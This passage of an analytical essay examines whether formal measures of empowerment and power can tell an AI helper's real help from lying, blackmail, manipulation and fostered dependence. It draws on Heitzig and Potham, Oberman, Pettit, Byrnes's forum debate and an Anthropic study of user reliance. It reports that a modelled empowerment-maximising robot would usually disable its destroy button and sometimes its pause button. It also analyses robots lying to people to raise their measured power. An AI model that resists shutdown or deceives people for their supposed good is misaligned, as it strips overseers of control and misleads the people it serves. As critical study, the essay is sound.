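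A robot that looked further ahead would also consider what would happen if the hunters discovered the lie. Suppose they would then ignore the robot before the next hunt and join it one time in five, instead of the four times in five they would have joined after an honest meeting. Each hunter would lose 0.66 bits. With one later hunt at stake, the lie is still worth telling if the chance of discovery is below about 22%. With ten later hunts, the chance must be below about 2%. Looking further ahead would therefore deter the robot only from lies that people are likely to discover.

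### A penalty on false beliefs

As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to the robot's reward for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage the robot from lying about what other people are likely to do and encourage it to share its predictions.

If the robot lied only to C, C would think there was a 90% chance of B joining, when the real chance was still 20%. B's effective number would rise to 1.81. C's would stay at 1.04, although C would come home with nothing 72% of the time. Without the penalty, the robot would count this as an improvement, since one hunter gains and the other, by this measure, loses nothing. With the penalty, the robot would have to weigh C's false belief against B's gain, and a heavy enough penalty would stop it from lying.

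The penalty wouldn't stop the lie to both hunters, because it compares only their beliefs about each other's behaviour with their predicted behaviour. Before the robot spoke, each hunter thought there was a 20% chance of the other joining and was right, so the gap was zero. If the invented promises raise both the believed and the actual chance to 90%, the gap is still zero, even though the promises are false.

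For the same reason, it would miss A's lie about the dust, which is about B's lungs rather than what anyone will do. It would also miss manipulation that needs no false belief. For example, a robot could make both hunters feel so guilty about letting each other down that they joined nine times in ten, and each could correctly expect this of the other.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses a broader penalty, which the researcher Max Harms offers as a stopgap. It penalises an AI system for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms concedes that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes, who wrote the post, adds that plain facts can also change what people want. A robot under this penalty might avoid manipulating B, but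 it might also avoid telling her honestly what electricians earn.

### Is it wrong if it works?

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure the robot's manipulation would need a remedy. Such effects occur only when they increase people's power overall, so "it is not clear whether they should be considered undesirable or not".

Some philosophers also doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that it isn't even "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that the fact that an act is manipulative doesn't always count against it. He argues this because no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts many harmless influences as manipulation, including calming someone's insecurities by non-rational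 means so that a social occasion goes well. He may be right about manipulation in general, but this doesn't excuse A, whose manipulation involved deception.

Sarah Buss's argument bears more directly on B. She holds that manipulation doesn't take away the victim's choice and usually relies on the victim making one, and B did choose the course. Buss also thinks that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. But accepting some flattery on a date doesn't mean accepting lies about one's lungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen for themselves. B wanted to keep both her job and her health, and could have done so.

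The opposite view is that A's lie is wrong, whatever its results, because of how it treats B's reasoning. B reasoned sensibly from what A told her, so Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation fits better than saying the lie bypassed her reasoning. He argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons and turn it to their own ends. Even well-meaning manipulators do this, because they impose an end on the other person, namely that the person should succeed. A used B's good sense about her health to carry out a decision that A had made for her.

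*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The first is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The second is that it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less. The second objection is a good reason for A to hesitate, because B may know something about her own life that A doesn't. If A turns out to have been right about the course, only the second objection becomes weaker.

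The teacher's manipulation leaves the student more autonomous than she would have been. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, then the teacher seems to have done nothing wrong. A defender of that view could answer that the teacher undermined the student's autonomy for a while but increased it overall. This would explain why the manipulation could be justified on balance, and why persuading her honestly would still have been better.

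That last judgement is the best evidence that the complaint is about the means. Suppose A could have got B onto the same course by introducing her to two electricians who enjoy their work. She would have had the same 16 jobs and gain of 17 bits, but almost everyone would think A should have done this instead of lying. The results are the same, so they can't explain the preference. The test would also give 17 bits if A had spent months making B feel guilty, or had threatened to throw her out of their shared flat.

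Heitzig and Potham build this indifference into their measure with an axiom they call consequentialism. Under this axiom, a person's capability for a goal depends only on how probable each course of events is. If a true assurance and a false one give the hunters the same chances of attaining each goal, they have the same power in both cases.

Byrnes would question whether the difference in means is as clear as it seems. When someone acts on a liar's story, people tend to see the act as coming from the liar's will. Byrnes argues that this intuition depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's own choices have no earlier causes. Honest advice is also an outside cause of what B does, so it is hard to draw a general line between counsel and manipulation. But judging A's case doesn't require one, because A knowingly told B something false.

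### Help by wrongful means

A's lie was also help, but only in the loosest sense of the word, in which any aid or benefit counts. It wasn't help in Tuomela's sense, because B never had the chance to accept or refuse being deceived. Nor was it help in Bottazzi and Troquard's sense, because B was trying to stay where she was.

Another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is easier to call help. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. If the partner controlled her money and movements, leaving gives her many more options, and it is also what she had decided to do. The encyclopedia considers it plausible that Irving doesn't act wrongly on balance, though he should have used an honest method if he could find one.

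"Help by wrongful means" seems the fairest description of Irving's case, and also of A's if benefiting someone is enough to count as helping them. Under this description, B can be glad of her qualification and still never trust A again. The test can't give this description because it produces only one number, and we can't tell from that number how much deception a gain of 17 bits would justify.

Several accounts of manipulation focus directly on the means of influence. *Interpersonal Manipulation* sets out Michael Klenk's account, on which manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A robot that chooses its words only for their effect on a power score fits this description almost by design. The robot would fit it even if its words were true, so the account may be too broad, but it does identify what is worrying about such a robot.

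*Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), by Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, proposes two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, that separate manipulative from non-manipulative influence. It also proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" for how manipulative an influence is. Applying such a test here would presumably mean considering what B would have done if A had told her what A was trying to do, and she would have stayed at the warehouse.

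The hunters might still have gone after the stag if the robot had told them openly that it was urging both of them to go. Each would have had a reason to expect the other to go, and the robot wouldn't have had to invent any promises. So the two deceptions are not equally bad, though each gives the people deceived more options.

A defender could reply that the test was meant only to measure effects, and that a wrongful gain in ability is still a gain. That is fair if the auditor has another way to detect lies. But it doesn't help an engineer who trains an assistant to raise its user's empowerment, because the training would reward the assistant for lying to B about the dust whenever it predicted that she would ignore good advice.

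## Do options count if the helper can withdraw them?

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment and still leave them with options that last only as long as it cooperates. In the hallway example from Du and colleagues, the robot could either clear the blocked hallway or carry the person through it. Suppose there are two rooms on the person's side of the blockage and six beyond it. Without help, the person can reach two rooms and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot clears the hallway or carries them to any room they name, they can reach all eight and have 3 bits, so both count as the same amount of help under the test.

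If the robot then breaks down, the person with the clear hallway still has 3 bits, and the person who relied on being carried has 1.

Du and colleagues think that either kind of help can be appropriate and that the line between assisting people and doing their tasks for them isn't clear. For example, someone with a broken leg gains little from a clear hallway.

### The helper as it is, gone, or at its worst

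An analyst who measures B's empowerment could assume that A will carry on as before, disappear, or do whatever is worst for B. The table gives B's empowerment in bits under each assumption.

| What the robot does | Robot carries on as before | Robot gone | Robot at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the hallway and leaves for good | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clears the hallway and stays nearby | 3 | 3 | 0 |
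| Carries the person on request | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros are there because a robot strong enough to carry someone is strong enough to hold them still.

The same comparison works for how well B can achieve a particular goal u. Let V(π, σ) be the value B gets, judged by u, when B follows policy π and A follows policy σ. The three figures are then

- as A behaves now: max over π of V(π, A's actual policy)
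- with A gone: max over π of V(π, no A)
- with A at its worst: max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what they can guarantee for each goal they might have, whatever the other agent does. One situation gives more power than another only if it guarantees at least as much for every goal, so some pairs of situations have no ranking. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere each have an advantage the other lacks.

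The worst-case figure can never exceed the figure for A's actual behaviour, because that behaviour is one of the things A could do. The difference between the figures for A's actual behaviour and A's absence shows how much B depends on A continuing to help, and how much A can threaten to take away. The robot that carries the person and the robot that clears the hallway each give them 2 bits, but only the first can take those bits back just by leaving. It can threaten to stop carrying the person unless they sign over their savings. So when help has to be continuous, the test counts as help the same amount that A can threaten to withdraw.

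### The kindly master

Oberman's worst-case definition quantifies an idea that the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed over decades. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit holds that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, even if it never does. Interfering includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking for or against the government, but lets them say what they like. The employee has latitude but not liberty, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

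The original empowerment measure misses this dependence even if the analyst assumes the worst case. Suppose the employee can speak for the government, speak against it or stay silent, and the employer can fire only people who speak. With the indulgent employer, there are three possible outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If the employer fired everyone who spoke, there would still be three, because the measure counts being fired after speaking for the government and being fired after speaking against it as separate outcomes, just as it counted the penalty as an outcome in the blackmail case.

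Counting what the employee can guarantee gives a different answer. They can guarantee staying silent and keeping the job. If they speak, they can't guarantee either keeping the job or losing it, because the employer decides whether to fire them. If the possible goals are exact combinations of speech and job outcome, the employee can guarantee only one, which is 0 bits. This measure therefore reflects the employer's power before anyone has made a threat.

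The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the traditional example of a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is the absence of actual interference, these slaves are freer than those of a cruel master, and a slave who learns to humour his master becomes freer as he gets better at it. Pettit and others in the republican tradition reject both conclusions. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". An empowerment test that takes the master's behaviour as given would lead to the same two conclusions, and would count each improvement in the master's mood as help.

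Power over someone isn't always domination, though. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he answers to her for how he uses the keys, so his power isn't arbitrary. The same could be said of the bank in Mindanao that locked customers' savings on terms the customers had set.

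### Does all cooperation create dependence?

Taken literally, the worst-case standard implies that domination is almost everywhere. Everyone on a bus depends on the driver not to crash deliberately, and a surgeon's patient can guarantee very little while unconscious. People who cooperate closely usually have more ways to hurt each other than strangers do. A measure that scores nearly everyone near zero isn't much use for distinguishing good helpers from bad ones.

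Pettit asks for less than this. He wants people to have adequate, not absolute, security, and only in the "basic liberties", the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Security is adequate if people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The law doesn't have to provide all of it, because social norms and the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the powerful. By this standard, the employer who can fire people for their politics threatens their freedom, but the bus driver doesn't threaten anyone's.

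Formally, this would mean taking the minimum only over the actions A could get away with. That seems a better standard, but an auditor can't apply it using only a model of doors and hallways. They also need to know the law, the local norms and which choices count as basic.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) argues that Pettit's ideal contradicts itself. On Simpson's argument, the people can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, but that power also lets them dominate any individual. A robot assistant raises a similar problem, since anyone able to overrule it on B's behalf may also be able to turn it against B. This is a serious objection to requiring that nobody be able to interfere with B's options. It has less force if those options only need to be adequately secure, because then the people who control the robot can keep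 their power as long as they are restrained from misusing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different objection, that children are subject to their parents' arbitrary power, yet few people want to free them from it. Dependence on a benevolent helper can be worth having, and children usually become less dependent over time.

### Help that builds ability

The one-year-old learning to eat with a spoon becomes less dependent on his father as he practices. He had 1 bit of control with his father as a backup and 0.32 bits alone. If practice raises his success rate from 50% to 90%, he still has 1 bit with his father there, but he now has 0.76 bits alone. If his father had instead fed him whenever he opened his mouth, the child would also have had 1 bit at every meal, but still only 0.32 bits alone. We can tell which kind of help built the child's ability only by measuring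 his control without his father.

Dependence can also grow. Oberman describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows them turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. Oberman models this with ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

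Here η is how much each use adds to reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice 63% of the time after 100 uses. If δ is also 0.01, reliance levels off at 50%.

In Oberman's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a worthwhile task and an easy, worthless one. Without an advisor, they would always choose the worthwhile task. In the worst case, an advisor would always recommend the worthless one. Although the person is always free to ignore the advice, they can then guarantee only 1 − ε of the value, or 37% after those 100 uses.

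The equation, which Oberman calls a caricature, leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan. The worst-case calculation also holds ε fixed however bad the advice becomes. A driver whose assistant directs them into a lake will presumably stop listening to it, so the calculation is more convincing for bad advice that is hard to recognise.

Oberman notes that skills can also fade, though the model doesn't include this. Suppose a driver could reliably find 20 places before getting the assistant, can find 1,000 with it, and after a year could find only ten alone. If each place is a possible goal, the driver's goal-attainment power was 4.32 bits before the assistant and is 9.97 bits with it, but would be 3.32 bits if the assistant stopped working. The assistant adds 5.64 bits while it works, but it has reduced the driver's unaided power by 1 bit. The lost skill doesn't change plain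 empowerment, because the car can still go everywhere it could before.

*Who's in Charge?* doesn't count sailors as disempowered when they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. That seems right for most sailors, because GPS rarely fails. It would be wrong for a sailor whose GPS supplier might cut them off in mid-ocean.

### Planning for the helper's failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot's model of the world should include a small chance, at every step, that the robot stops working temporarily or permanently. This is meant to discourage it from making people too dependent on its presence. They also suggest including a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts minimising people's power. The robot would then plan for its own worst behaviour as an unlikely possibility, which is less drastic than judging everything by the worst case.

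In the hallway example, suppose clearing the hallway takes the robot five steps, during which the person has only 1 bit of empowerment, while carrying them gives them 3 bits immediately. Over 100 steps, a robot that never fails does better by carrying the person, because they lose 2 bits at each of the five clearing steps, or 10 in total. If the robot instead has a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step, the person loses about 74 bits on average when it carries them. When it clears the hallway, they lose about 19, which includes the 10 bits lost during clearing and the risk that the robot fails before finishing. Clearing is better whenever the chance of failure is above roughly one in 900 per step.

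Heitzig and Potham's actual objective is more complicated than a sum of bits, and they suggest the idea as a possible adjustment but don't test it. Someone would have to choose the failure rate. If it is too high, the robot may insist on teaching people things they would rather have done for them, such as teaching medicine to a patient who only wants a diagnosis.

Dependence also affects whether their robot would let people switch it off. In one of their models, a person has more power with the robot's help than without it, and the robot controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. The robot usually disables the destroy button, but it leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press it or would lose too much power while the robot was paused. When pausing reduces the person's power by 10 bits, the robot keeps the button working only if the chance of someone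 pressing it is below about one in 11 at each step. By their approximation, doubling the loss roughly halves that limit. The more people depend on the robot, the more reason it would therefore have to stop them from pausing it, in order to preserve their empowerment.

### Reliance on a deployed assistant

Some evidence of how often people come to depend on an assistant comes from the 1.5 million conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, which consumers had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three ways a conversation could disempower someone and four "amplifying factors" that might make this more likely. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient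 standard on a scale with four levels. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation showed | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment to the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
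| Amplifying factor: reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: treating the assistant as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Of these, reliance is closest to having options that a helper can withdraw. Severe reliance means the user seemed unable to function without the assistant. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 such conversations daily, though many could come from the same people.

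Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily handing over their judgement, with questions such as "what should I do?", while Claude went along with it. The potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The higher ratings mentioned earlier for potentially disempowering conversations come from this sample. But approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, often because they regretted it. Approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings therefore seem to reflect a loss mainly when the user has noticed it, and someone whose skills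 are fading may not notice until the assistant is unavailable.

Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in this sample over the year. The researchers can't say why, since the people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

The study can't show that using Claude made anyone dependent. It covers one company's product, and it analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track how a user changes over time. People in crisis may also rely on an assistant because they were already struggling. The study's definition mostly leaves out lost skills, and its first filter removed purely technical conversations, so a programmer who could no longer write code without Claude would probably not appear in the results.

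The researchers recommend following users across many conversations and running randomised trials. A trial could test whether an assistant builds ability or dependence by giving it to some people and not others for several months, then measuring what both groups can do without it.

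## Can a better measure of power repair the test?

Goal-attainment power corrects some of empowerment's mistakes. For example, it falls when a liar swaps the labels on two buttons. But like empowerment, it fails to detect ordinary blackmail, and it counts the lie about the warehouse dust as help. Changing the formula's parameters won't fix these two failures, because they follow from its assumptions.

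### What goal-attainment power assumes

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from seven axioms about how a person's capabilities for different goals combine into a single measure of power. Neutrality means every goal counts equally. Reliability preference means shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. If B would reach each of two goals half the time, and A changes this to 80% for one and 20% for the other, the effective number of attainable goals rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Another axiom makes power over unrelated parts of life add up, so 2 bits in the kitchen and 3 in the garden make 5. The seven axioms determine the formula except for its unit and exact exponent.

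Any neutral measure fails to detect blackmail, whatever exponent it uses. B can attain two combinations of money and secret for certain both before and after the threat, so the measure must give both situations the same score.

Because the measure gives more weight to reliable outcomes, the test would also count A as helping B when A makes a blackmail threat more certain. Suppose there is an even chance that A will publish the photograph if B doesn't pay. B's effective number of attainable goals is then 1.5, which is 1 for paying and staying safe plus a quarter for each of the two possible results of refusing. If A becomes certain to publish, the number goes back up to 2, a gain of 0.42 bits.

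### How a robot built on it would behave

Most of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict for their robot is more attractive than this. In the earlier example, the robot asks once for confirmation if the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. By the same formula, it wouldn't ask at all at an error rate of 1%, and it would ask twice at 30%. At 50% it wouldn't ask either, because the answers would carry no information.

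The robot would also make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Suppose B has two unmarked buttons, one that makes the robot bring tea and one that makes it bring coffee, so B gets the intended drink half the time. If the robot commits to bringing tea for the left button and coffee for the right, B's effective number of attainable goals rises from 0.5 to 2, a gain of 2 bits. In the 2025 version of their framework, Heitzig and Potham strengthen this incentive by modelling people as expecting the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot, not because it is realistic.

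Commitments could partly repair the test for cases where the helper can withdraw its help. A robot that had bound itself to keep carrying someone past the blocked hallway could no longer threaten to stop, though it could still break down.

The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, which is less comforting. Suppose losing the robot reduces a person's power by 10 bits, the robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, and there is a 5% chance at each step that someone pauses it. By Heitzig and Potham's approximation, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of someone pressing it was below about one in 1,000 per step. In their model, a working button adds just 1 bit to the person's power because it doubles the number of combined goals, so under neutrality the ability to shut down a powerful machine counts as much as the ability to switch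 a lamp on or off.

Their way of combining different people's power does help with bystanders. Instead of adding up bits, which could let an assistant freeze a bystander, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with little power. Suppose an action raises the user from 1 bit to 5 and freezes the bystander, who falls from 3 bits to 0. The plain sum rises by 1 bit, but with ξ at 1, P falls from 0.68 to −0.04, so the robot would leave the bystander alone. P still allows a good deal of coercion, as long as the victim keeps some options. It also rises whenever someone transfers power from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions, so it would approve of many of Robin Hood's robberies.

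### Weighting options by their value

Economists who study freedom of choice ran into the problem with neutrality long ago. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three plausible assumptions force anyone who ranks menus by freedom to count the options:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

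The menus {x} and {y} tie by the first assumption, so {x, z} and {y, z} tie by the third. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same length tie, and the second assumption then implies that longer menus rank above shorter ones. In a deterministic world, empowerment likewise ranks situations by the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three dreadful options would then offer as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. He thought the freedom a set of options offers must depend partly on how the person values them. This means rejecting the first assumption, since being able only to starve is worse than being able only to eat well.

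Weighting options by their value makes it possible to detect blackmail. Suppose B gives a value of 1 to keeping both the money and the secret, 0.6 to paying and keeping the secret, and 0.1 to keeping the money and being exposed. The threat lowers the total value of B's options from 1.6 to 0.7, a loss of 1.19 bits. If exposure would be only mildly embarrassing and B values that outcome at 0.5, the loss is 0.54 bits. A serious threat therefore produces a larger loss than a minor one, a difference that a plain count of immediate outcomes couldn't show.

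The drawback is that somebody has to supply the values. This may be easier than it sounds, because an auditor can assume without asking B that B would rather not be exposed, jailed or killed. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect that they could draw up their list of possible goals from statistical data about human goals, without data about any particular person. But averages are a poor guide to people with unusual aims. A protester may want to be arrested, and a couple who long for a child may not care how many holidays they give up.

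Learning each person's values would avoid this mistake but weaken the protection that made empowerment attractive. If the robot weighted goals by their probability, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, a designer could adjust how fast it learns and forgets to choose a point between an agent that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant. Suppose the robot becomes 98% sure that B wants the garden and not the street. Locking the street door would then reduce B's measured power by only 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit if both goals counted equally. A robot that knows B well therefore has little reason to protect options that B might want later. If A has manipulated B, the robot will also learn the desires that A instilled.

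Even with perfect values, the measure doesn't distinguish blackmail from a parking fine that costs the driver just as much. It measures how bad the change is for B, but not whether A had a right to make the demand.

### Counting only clear gains and losses

Oberman's definition of power, which compares two situations goal by goal, suggests a more cautious rule. A change is a gain only if B can attain some goal more reliably than before and none less reliably. It is a loss if B can attain some goal less reliably and none more reliably. In all other cases, the rule leaves the two situations unranked, so mathematicians would call the ranking a partial order.

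The rule fixes the case in which A locks the room where B's daughter is and opens six others. B can no longer reach one of the original goals, so the change doesn't count as help, however many rooms A opens. The rule therefore avoids having to decide how many empty rooms would make up for losing access to the daughter's.

The rule also leaves most real trades undecided. Blackmail removes one option and adds another, so the rule can't classify it, and the same is true of having a child or moving to another city. Suppose there are ten possible options, and each has an even chance of being available before a change and an independent even chance of being available after it. The rule gives a result only if one set of available options contains the other, and the chance of that is 2 × (3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 options it is 0.6%. Real changes are less random, since locking a door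 usually leaves everything else in place, but the rule will rarely give a clear result for an influence that alters much of someone's life.

Knowing the order of B's preferences would settle more cases. An analyst could try to pair each option B had before with a different option B has now. If the number of options is the same, and B likes none of the new options more than its partner and at least one of them less, B has lost. Blackmail then counts as a loss, because B can still pay, as before, but refusing now leads to exposure, when previously B could keep both the money and the secret. This method requires only the order of B's preferences, not their strength, so it is probably the way to catch blackmail that needs the least information about B. But it still treats a penalty from a court like one from a criminal, and it can't settle cases where B's best option is worse than before but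 B's worst option is better.

### Testing belief, consent and means separately

None of these measures deals with influence that gives someone more options by dishonest means. An auditor could instead keep a measure of power and add three questions:

1. Did A use force, threaten a penalty or put pressure on B's reasoning?
2. Did A deliberately cause a false belief that affected what B did?
3. If A restricted B's options or changed B's desires, did B agree to it?

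The auditor has to look for threats and lies before giving any weight to consent, because a robbery victim who hands over the wallet has also agreed to do so. This requires an account of what makes something a threat, which involves disputes about baselines.

These questions work for several cases where the measures failed. The lie about the dust counts as a gain in power by deception, whatever its size in bits. The questions also identify the lie about the roses in the garden, even though it took nothing away from B. The bank in Mindanao passes the third question because its customer had agreed to the lock.

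A comment under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* proposes a stricter rule for changing people's preferences than for changing their predictions. An AI system that changes someone's plans by accurately describing what will happen needs only to be honest, but changing what the person likes also requires explicit consent. The commenter would probably agree to start enjoying salads more than burgers, for example, but would want to be asked first.

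This seems a good rule for deliberate changes, but consent is weaker evidence than it looks. As another comment points out, some people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. Agreeing to a process because they expected it to help doesn't mean they consented to everything that happened during it. The rule would also be hard to apply in ordinary conversation, where people often change one another's tastes without planning to.

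An engineer can use a measure of power differently from an auditor. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could pursue its user's goals but be forbidden to take any action that would reduce people's long-term power below its present level. Because this assistant would get no reward for raising B's power, it would gain nothing extra by lying to her about the dust. But the limit wouldn't forbid the lie, so the engineer would still need a rule about honesty. A strict limit may also be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is about to cut off six of eight villages and the best flood bank would save only two of the six, every available action breaks the limit.

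The table shows how each approach classifies seven cases from earlier sections. Every column except the first uses a model of how the person would really behave. The savings case starts after the customer has signed up, and the threat to kill is assessed over a long horizon.

| Case | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | Value-weighted options | Partial order | Power plus the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
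| Blackmail | No change | No change | Coercion | No verdict | Coercion |
| Threat to kill | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion | No verdict | Coercion |
| Locked savings | Coercion | Depends on the forecast | Depends on which of her wishes count | No verdict | Not coercion |
| Swapped labels | No change | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion | Deception |
| Mockery that changes B's desires | No change | No change | No change | No change | Manipulation |
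| Lie that widens B's options | Help | Help | Depends on how B values her old job | No verdict | Gain by deception |
| Help the robot can withdraw | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |

The three questions don't reveal anything wrong with help that can be withdrawn, because the robot may be honest, welcome and gentle. To show the dependence, the auditor needs another calculation, with the robot gone or at its worst. In the mockery case, the verdict depends entirely on the question about pressure, which the auditor can answer only by telling manipulation from honest persuasion.

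### Does manipulation have an exact definition?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes's current guess is that neither manipulation nor empowerment has a useful "True Name". Some AI safety researchers use that term for a definition precise enough to hold up even when a very capable AI system looks for ways around it. He means empowerment in the everyday sense, since the formal measure, channel capacity, is exactly defined but ignores changes in what people want.

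His argument starts from how people come to believe in free will:

1. People project their feelings onto the world. Birthdays seem exciting in themselves, and some things seem unpredictable in themselves.
2. When something moves unpredictably but reliably ends up at the same result, people say it wants that result. It is hard to predict exactly how someone will reach for a coffee cup, but easy to predict that they will drink from it.
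3. People apply the same idea to their own minds, and picture a self whose wants have no earlier cause.
4. An act then seems to be someone's own if it traces back to that self, and manipulated if it traces back to another person's. Empowerment means that the self gets what it wants.

But every want has earlier causes, such as a hormone that causes hunger. If the causes of B's choice can always be traced back beyond B, there is no exact point at which advice becomes manipulation. Byrnes adds that people choose between the words "influence" and "manipulation" partly by whether they approve. For example, a less kind title for *How to Win Friends and Influence People* could describe much the same thing as manipulating people into liking you.

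Byrnes considers several replacement definitions. One would require an AI system not to care what people end up wanting after it has informed them. He thinks this matches people's intuitions well, but doubts that such a system could explain anything difficult. He wants an AI system that, like a "disagreeable nerd", notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them, but beliefs are too entangled with desires for it to affect only the beliefs. Another option is to let the system learn from people's own judgements of which conversations are good, but a system with other aims could gradually shift those judgements.

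One commenter replies that deception, at least, can be described without free will. A tells B something false, B believes it, and B acts on it in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes answers that particular examples don't have to involve free will explicitly, and that he meant the intuition mainly as background to his search for a definition. The commenter seems right about deception, so the question about false beliefs is better founded than the question about pressure. The lie about the dust counts as deception regardless of where B's wants came from.

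John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that an exact definition of non-manipulation probably does exist. He suggests that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into subproblems and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often do its own job better by taking over another part's goal, but if the parts regularly did this, the whole system couldn't pursue any complicated plan. Capable minds must therefore have some way of stopping their parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at the same method, though he admits that his argument doesn't show what it is.

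Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where the eye focuses on one patch but the rest stays in the back of the mind. Someone drying a sweater before going out still remembers that they want to look nice, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. A further comment objects that people do lose sight of the larger aim, because the subproblem takes up attention that the aim needs. Another points out that people who need to buy food will set themselves a reminder, but won't make themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

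That last example suggests there is something to explain, but the explanation may not carry over from the parts of a mind to two people. The parts receive their subgoals from a shared goal, so a part that interferes with the others spoils the plan it was meant to serve. A and B may share no goal, so A could manipulate B for years without harming A's own plans.

Even Jacob Cannell, who has argued that human empowerment is almost all an AI system needs to aim for, doesn't expect that objective to rule out manipulation. Byrnes had read him as hoping that an AI system would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself and then apply the idea to people. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view, and that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated". An AI system that maximised people's empowerment might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. Cannell may be right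 that any other objective faces the same trade-off, as parents do with their children.

Max Harms defended his penalty on changes in people's values by separating values from plans. If an AI system tells him that the shop is closed, he will stop planning to go there but still want what he was going to buy, so the penalty would not apply. The penalty is meant to stop the system from telling him intense stories about the suffering of pigs until he cares more about pigs. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that his criticism might have been overstated. He still has no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI system he studies.

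Harms's distinction answers part of the earlier objection to his penalty. A robot could tell B what electricians earn, because this would change her plans but not what she cares about. But the penalty also applies when true information changes what someone cares about, so it would discourage the robot from accurately describing a pig farm to someone who had never thought about one.

Several commenters think Byrnes is too pessimistic, because some cases of manipulation are clear and people can judge the rest for themselves. This answer works better for an auditor than for an engineer. An auditor who reads a transcript in which A spends months mocking B for loving gardens can object without an exact definition and leave the borderline cases open. An engineer who trains an assistant to achieve a goal without manipulating anyone has a harder problem, because training will favour any manipulation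 the engineer's definition misses.
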